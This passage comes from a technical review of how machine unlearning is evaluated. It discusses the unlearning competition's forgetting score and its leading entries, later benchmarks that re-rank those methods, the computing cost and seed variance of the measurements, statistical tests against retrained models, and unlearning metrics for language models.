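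Oleszko's method had the highest F but also the largest accuracy penalty. SCRUB had high accuracy on both the retain and test sets but a low F. Kookmin and the third-placed entry, by Seif Eddine Achour, did well on the retain set but worse on test images, and team Forget's entry did the reverse. The final score treats these losses alike, although a drop on test images is probably worse for anyone who wants to use the classifier on new faces.

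The two phases can only partly be swapped between entries. Achour's repair phase gives photographs from the most common age group twenty times the weight of others. When Triantafillou and colleagues put it into Kookmin's and Fanchuan's entries without retuning anything else, Kookmin's improved slightly but Fanchuan's got worse.

### Why the accuracy gap is a poor proxy

F takes hundreds of models to compute, so it would be convenient if something simpler gave the same answer. The most common measure in unlearning research is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuning does badly on both measures. It left 93.6% accuracy on the forget set, against 85.6% for retraining, and had the lowest F. (The text of the 2024 paper also calls its accuracy gap the "lowest", but a gap of 8 points is a bad result on a measure where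 smaller is better, so this looks like a slip.)

Beyond fine-tuning, the two measures often give conflicting results. Triantafillou and colleagues found several methods with similar accuracy gaps and very different F. Accuracy measures only whether the right age group is ranked first. If retrained models give a face a 60% chance of belonging to the right group and unlearned models give it 99.9%, both count as correct, though almost any attack could tell them apart. Errors on different people can also cancel out, so an unlearned model that retains what it learned about 20 faces and has become unusually bad at 20 others may have a gap of zero.

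Shibata and colleagues reran the top five entries on CIFAR-10, with 2% of the training data to forget. Retrained models classified 87.2% of the forget set correctly. Kookmin's entry classified 92.3% correctly, the furthest of the five from retraining, yet it had the highest final score, 0.017. Fanchuan's entry was 1.3 points away from retraining and scored 0.0004. Both had 86.3% accuracy on test images, so the difference in score must come almost entirely from F. Shibata and colleagues plotted the confidence that Fanchuan's unlearned models gave one image and found it bunched tightly around a single value. An attack with two thresholds can easily pick out a cluster like that, even if the average accuracy is close to that of retrained models.

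### How much progress the entries made

Triantafillou and colleagues describe the entries' lead over published methods as substantial progress, but add that the entrants had developed their methods by trying to improve this score. The attacks were secret, but entrants could see a public score for their submissions. Oleszko tuned the entry's settings on those scores and, according to the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, considered tuning very important for doing well. Achour doubted the standard, arguing that the retrained model is not always ideal and that similarity to it is not a very good measure of how well a method unlearns.

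To make the comparison fairer, Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the published methods on the final score too. For most methods, they tried three values for each of three settings, scored each of the 27 combinations ten times, and kept the best. This is generous, since few users could do that much tuning. But it changes only the methods' settings, and the methods themselves may have been designed for another purpose. The search was also small. For NegGrad+, the best value for the setting that balances forgetting against retaining was the most extreme one tried, so a wider search might have found a better one.

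They also tested the methods on a second dataset, FEMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They cut it to the size of the face dataset and again kept each person's examples together, with 467 in the forget set. They ran each method once with its settings from the faces and once after light tuning around those settings. Only some of the competition entries kept their lead, and Random Label beat several of them. Oleszko's entry was by far the best without retuning, while the search found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan's. Achour's could not run unchanged because its weighting assumed ten classes. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that more tuning might change the order, so the test shows how easily a method transfers, not how well it could perform if fully tuned.

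Shibata and colleagues measured final scores that show how much the ranking can change. They adjusted only the fine-tuning settings. For the fifth-placed team, toshi_k and marvelworld, they used one of its two methods, the one that transposes the grids of weights in the convolutional layers before retraining.

| Entry and leaderboard place | Faces, 2% to forget | Faces, 0.5% to forget | CIFAR-10, 2% to forget | CIFAR-10, 0.5% to forget |
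|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan (1st) | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Kookmin (2nd) | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Achour (3rd) | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Oleszko (4th) | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| toshi_k and marvelworld (5th) | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Oleszko's entry fell from first to last on the same faces when the forget set shrank from 2% to 0.5% of the training data. Its score of 0.087 was the highest in the table, although its accuracy on test images was only 86.1%, compared with 95.8% for retraining. Its forgetting more than offset an error rate over three times as high. Even 0.087 is far below the score of about 1 that perfect forgetting would give.

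All these tests used the competition's own score, but Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) used different measures in *Deep Unlearn*. They compared 18 methods, including seven competition entries, on nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network. Each method had to forget a random 10% of the training data, after 300 trials to find good settings. One measure added up the relative differences between a method's accuracy and a retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets. The other was the failure rate of a simple membership inference attack. For each measure, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups.

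Kookmin's entry was in the best group for accuracy in eight of the nine combinations and for resisting the attack in all nine. The transposition method was in the best group for accuracy in seven and for resisting the attack in all nine. Both also did well on CIFAR-10 against U-LiRA, the closest of these tests to the competition's. This is good evidence that at least two entries do more than score well on one metric. Fanchuan's winning entry was less reliable, reaching the best group for accuracy in six combinations and for resisting the attack in five.

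Fine-tuning had the lowest F in the competition comparison but did very well here, with eight and six. Cadet and colleagues recommend it as a baseline. Their conclusion probably differs partly because they tuned extensively and partly because their measures can miss what F detects.

Their ranking also loses information. They checked how often each method offered a trade-off between forgetting and accuracy that no other method beat. Fine-tuning did so in three combinations, but Kookmin's entry, their overall favourite, never did. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Kookmin's entry resisted the simple attack perfectly but had only 38% test accuracy, compared with 55% for retraining.

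Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, judged the entries less favourably. They tested 23 methods, four of them from the competition, in six scenarios and with 11 measures, using the settings each method's inventors had specified. When the task was to forget 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the retrained model classified 92.9% of test images and 90.1% of the forgotten ones correctly. Fanchuan's entry kept 92.3% accuracy on test images but still classified 99.9% of the forgotten images correctly. The transposition method's accuracy on test images fell to 65.6%. When the task was instead to remove a whole class, Fanchuan's entry closely matched retraining, with 0% accuracy on the class and little loss elsewhere.

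Li and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and one of their own measures would be misleading if used alone. They count unlearning as successful when an attack classifies forgotten images as never seen. In a test that removed a fifth of one class, three versions of the attack classified 98.7% to 100% of the forgotten images this way after SSD, but only 6.6% to 18.8% after retraining. SSD's result is so far from retraining's that it is a failure by the competition's definition.

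The two benchmarks' results differ most for the transposition method. After the search for settings in *Deep Unlearn*, it had 53% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to retraining's 55%, but with its original settings in *MUBox* it ruined the classifier. The datasets and forget sets differ, but tuning is the most likely explanation. Cadet and colleagues chose settings by comparing each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's. Someone handling a real deletion request would have to retrain a model to make that comparison, and would then have no need to unlearn.

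## What the measurement costs and how reliable it is

A single value of F with N = 1,024 takes 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues usually calculated F 20 times to see how much it varied by chance, and they compared four ways of supplying the models:

- *Full* trains new original and retrained models for every repetition. This is the statistically correct version, because the 20 values of F are independent.
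- *Bootstrapping* trains one pool of models and draws 1,024 of each kind from it at random for each repetition, so the same model can turn up more than once.
- *Reuse-N-N* trains 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once, and repeats only the unlearning.
- *Reuse-N-1* also starts every unlearning run from the same original model.

| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
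|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Competition (Reuse-N-1, one repetition) | 1 | 512 | 512 |

If the 56 seconds allowed in the competition was 10% to 20% of the time needed to retrain, training one age classifier took about five to nine minutes. At that speed, a single machine would need four to nine months to train the models for Full. Several unlearning methods can share those models, but each method needs its own unlearning runs, and tuning adds many more. The organisers' search for good settings took 138,240 unlearning runs for most of the published methods.

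### Which savings preserve the ranking

Full, bootstrapping and Reuse-N-N gave similar values of F and ranked the methods in the same order, so Reuse-N-N is good enough for ranking and needs 95% fewer trained models than Full. Its confidence intervals are less trustworthy because all 20 repetitions share the same original and retrained models and capture only the variation from unlearning. Enlarging the bootstrapping pool brought its results closer to those of Full, but drawing from the same pool more often did not.

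Reuse-N-1, the competition's own setup, was the exception. It underrated the entry by Fanchuan, which Triantafillou and colleagues attribute to the method being the most deterministic of those they compared. In the extreme case, a fully deterministic method that starts 512 times from the same original model produces 512 identical models. They all give the same output for a given photograph, which a two-threshold attack easily picks out. The method would get a terrible F even if its outputs, across many different original models, matched those of retrained models perfectly. The definition treats the original model as random too, so starting from only one original model doesn't estimate the right quantity.

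Fanchuan's entry won anyway. Other entries that used little randomness may have ranked lower than they deserved.

### Why more unlearning runs do not help

Many unlearning studies start from a single original model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much this matters by training ResNet-18 networks from 75 training seeds and running each unlearning method ten times on every network. The task was to forget one class of CIFAR-100, or of CIFAR-20, which sorts the same images into 20 broader classes.

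Suppose an evaluator averages some measurement, such as accuracy on the forget set, over $I$ original models with $J$ unlearning runs on each. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance due to randomness in unlearning. Extra unlearning runs shrink only the second term. With one original model, the first term stays at its full size however large $J$ becomes.

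UNSIR is a method that damages a model's knowledge of a class with artificial noise and then repairs its knowledge of the other classes. For this method, training contributed a variance of 38.6 to forget-set accuracy, and unlearning contributed 22.9. One unlearning run on one original model therefore has a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. Ten runs on the same original model reduce this only to 6.4 points, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 6.2. One run on each of ten original models reduces it to 2.5 points.

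These variances are averages, and they differed widely from one forgotten class to another. Lanyon and colleagues calculated that estimating UNSIR's forget-set accuracy to within half a point either way would need an average of 736 original models, with three unlearning runs on each. SSD is a deterministic method, but its published code gave results that varied from run to run, so they corrected the code first. The corrected version had a variance of 455 across original models, or a standard deviation of 21 points, which repeated runs on a single original model would not reveal. The training seed doesn't always matter this much, as forget-set accuracy hardly varied with random labels.

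Lanyon and colleagues write that the experiments by Triantafillou and colleagues use single training seeds. That is true of the competition, but the paper's default setup, Full, uses 1,024 training seeds in every repetition. The formula also doesn't apply directly to F, because F depends on the whole collection of models and is not an average of one value per model. But the result for Fanchuan's entry suggests that F has the same weakness when every run starts from one original model.

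### When evaluation costs more than retraining

The organisers acknowledge that an approximate method has no purpose if using it safely requires an evaluation that takes much more compute than retraining. They suggest that one answer may be to evaluate a method once and then use it for many unlearning requests.

An unlearning method that takes a fifth as long as retraining saves four-fifths of a training run per request. It would have to handle 2,560 requests to offset the training of the 2,048 models that Reuse-N-N requires, without counting the unlearning runs in the evaluation.

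This works only if performance carries over to new forget sets, and Triantafillou and colleagues say that assuming so would require strong evidence. The evidence so far is discouraging. Oleszko's entry dropped from first to last of five when Shibata and colleagues shrank the forget set, and some leading entries lost their advantage on FEMNIST.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, tested whether a method can handle every possible request in a deliberately simple task. A model learns to generate pairs of colours and shapes, and each request deletes one pair, such as the red circle. They counted a request as covered if an evaluator recognised the deletion in at least 90% of trials and falsely reported it in at most 5% of trials after the deletion of any other pair. In their main comparison, the best approximate method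 covered 98% of requests with 16 pairs, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256, while retraining covered every request. Most failures came from damage to pairs that the model should have kept.

Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that only retraining covers every request, but five of 28 configurations in their experiments also covered all 256 requests after 800 training updates. So approximate methods can cover every request on this task, but a good result on a few requests is weak evidence that they do.

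### How the reference depends on the recipe

Retrained models themselves differ according to the training recipe. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* examines this with a statistical test based on the hockey-stick divergence. For two distributions of models $P$ and $Q$, this is

$$\max_R \left\{ \Pr[P \in R] - e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[Q \in R] \right\},$$

which is the smallest δ that satisfies one of the two inequalities in the definition of unlearning. If it is zero in both directions, the inequalities hold with δ = 0. The test flags a method when the samples give strong evidence that the divergence is above zero.

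The experiment used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with ten random images to forget. It tested simplified versions of several unlearning methods and two kinds of model retrained from scratch without the ten images. One kind used a different batch size (the number of images processed at each step), and the other trained for half as many steps. With ε = 0, the test flagged both kinds every time. With ε = 0.1, it still flagged the models with fewer steps every time and those with the other batch size in 40% of trials. It flagged SSD and pruning in only 10% of trials and random labels never, although those models had trained on the ten images.

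A large ε can reflect a difference in training that has nothing to do with retaining information about the forget set. Oleszko's entry, which is close to a short retraining, could lose points because it trains for less time. The competition's definition does not treat such cases as false alarms, because it fixes one training recipe, which the organisers used for both the original and retrained models. Ideally, a test would check whether unlearned models match those from any recipe that excludes the forget set, but nobody has found a practical way to do this.

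*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), by one of the test's developers, adds a theoretical reason to give up the strict comparison. Other researchers have shown that standard unlearning algorithms cannot match retraining exactly unless they retrace the original training, so a sensitive enough test will always find a difference.

Dumoulin and colleagues instead propose a relative test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for comparing two samples. A method fails only if its models are significantly closer to the originals than to the retrained ones. Both kinds of models retrained with altered recipes passed every time, as did random labels. Fine-tuning, pruning and SSD failed every time, but the versions tested were too simple to support a ranking.

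SSD and pruning mostly passed the strict test at ε = 0.1, likely because ten images affect the classifier so little that even the original models are close to retrained ones. The relative test saves little computation, since it still needs many original and retrained models.

### Deletions that an evaluator cannot see

An evaluator can also miss a deletion that certainly took place. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one example at a time, and used a membership inference attack to try to detect each deletion. Many went undetected. For 7.8% of the examples, the attack failed when it used only the 36 dimensions that feed the classifier's final layer, but succeeded when it used 256 dimensions of the network's internal values. Other deletions went undetected in everything they tried. Some of these misses may be harmless, because an example has little influence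 to remove if the model behaves the same with and without it.

The colour and shape task shows how a poor choice of measurement can hide a deletion. Luo and colleagues drew 1,020 samples from each retrained model. They identified all 256 deletions when they counted pairs of colours and shapes, but could not reliably identify any when they counted colours and shapes separately in the same samples.

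They also proved a limit for evaluators that use one shared set of measurements to check every request. Suppose the evaluator computes a score for each of $n$ examples as a weighted sum of the measurements. Deleting any other example may produce a score at most $\rho$ times as large as deleting the right one. The number of independent measurements must then be at least

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}.$$

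For 256 examples and $\rho$ = 0.1, that means 73 measurements. The limit constrains anyone who hopes to check many requests with a few summary statistics, but it doesn't affect F much, because the competition's attacks use a separate output for each photograph.

Requests to delete several examples are also difficult to check, because a partial deletion can look complete. Luo and colleagues examined all 120 possible pairs of records from a set of 16. For each pair, they found a score that responded strongly to deleting both records and weakly to deleting two unrelated ones. When they added deletions of only one of the two requested records to the comparison, no score met the same standard for any pair.

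### Evaluating without retrained models

A company answering a deletion request usually has one unlearned model and no retrained ones. The SWAP test avoids retrained models, but the evaluator has to control how the data are split before training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that works on a finished model. They argue that training on a group of examples makes the network's responses to them statistically dependent on one another. Their test randomly splits the forget set in half and measures the dependence between the responses to the two halves. It then repeats this for examples known to be in the training data and examples known to be outside it, and checks which the forget set resembles more.

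Zhang and colleagues first tried the test on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data removed, the test's F1 score was 0.97 for groups of 2,000 images and 0.88 for groups of 400. (F1 is a standard measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, and is unrelated to F.) For a different network trained on house numbers, the score for groups of 400 was only 0.50, about as good as guessing. The competition's forget set had fewer than 500 photographs, so it would be a hard case for the test.

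The test can reveal failures that simpler measures miss. It classified 94% of groups from the forget set as unseen after retraining, 83% after unlearning with random labels and 4% after a method called Unroll. A simple membership inference attack had nearly the same success rate against all three. But a model can pass the test and still differ from a retrained one. The random-label models classified 98.5% or more of the forget set correctly, compared with 93.3% for retraining, so the competition's attacks might well tell the two apart. The evaluator must also keep suitable reference examples, and choosing them at random made the test unusable in one configuration.

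*When unlearning is free* addresses the computing time needed for unlearning, not for evaluation. Skipping examples that had little influence on the model cut the running time of leading competition entries by up to about half. However, the slowest method of finding those examples took seven hours for CIFAR-10 on one H100, a powerful AI chip, while skipping forget-set examples saved an average of 20 seconds when the task was to remove a whole class. On similar hardware, it would take over 1,200 such requests to make up for the seven hours. A faster method uses information recorded during training and adds almost no computing time, but the developer must have kept those records.

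The evidence that skipping these examples leaves F unchanged is also weak, because the CIFAR-10 test used only 20 models of each kind. With so few models, no finite estimate of ε can exceed ln 19, or about 2.9. A test this coarse could easily miss a moderate loss of privacy.

### Language models

Pretraining a large language model a thousand times to check one deletion is probably impractical. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure that uses a similar definition of unlearning but suits models that generate text. Their colleagues included Pedregosa and Dziugaite, two of the competition's organisers.

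Their measure, *generalized exposure*, starts from a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that compares a text from the forget set with reference texts the model has never seen. It is near 0 if the model finds the forgotten text far more predictable than the others, and around 0.5 if it finds them equally predictable. Generalized exposure is

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{retrained}}] - \ln \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{unlearned}}],$$

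where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many training and unlearning runs. If the inequalities hold with δ = 0, the two averages can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The absolute value of generalized exposure is therefore a lower bound on ε. If $g$ averages 0.5 for retrained models and 0.1 for unlearned ones, ε must be at least ln 5, or 1.6.

To save computation, Baluta and colleagues fully trained only two main models, one with the forgotten texts and one without. Both were translation models with 220 million parameters, which is small for a language model. A single model of each kind gives a poor estimate of an average over training runs, because results vary with the training seed.

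They also propose *relative exposure*, which needs no retrained model. It estimates how a retrained model would treat the forgotten text by measuring how the original model treats similar texts outside its training data. In their experiments, it measured the quality of unlearning as well as generalized exposure did. But it requires texts that are similar enough, and because it is an approximation, it no longer guarantees a lower bound on ε.

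Repeated training is more realistic when the data to be forgotten was added during fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, in about ten minutes, similar to the time they needed to train a ResNet-18.

Most evaluations of language models use other tests, such as checking whether supposedly forgotten knowledge is easy to recover. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some of these tests add so much new information that they may reteach the model that knowledge. Results also vary widely between tasks, and many evaluations rely on spurious correlations. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. They recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible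 and consider the task people will use the model for.

Comparison with a model retrained without the data would help to separate recovery from new learning. If the retrained model picks up the knowledge just as quickly from the same test, the unlearned model is probably also learning it from the test rather than recovering it. Evaluators rarely have such a retrained model when the data was used in pretraining.
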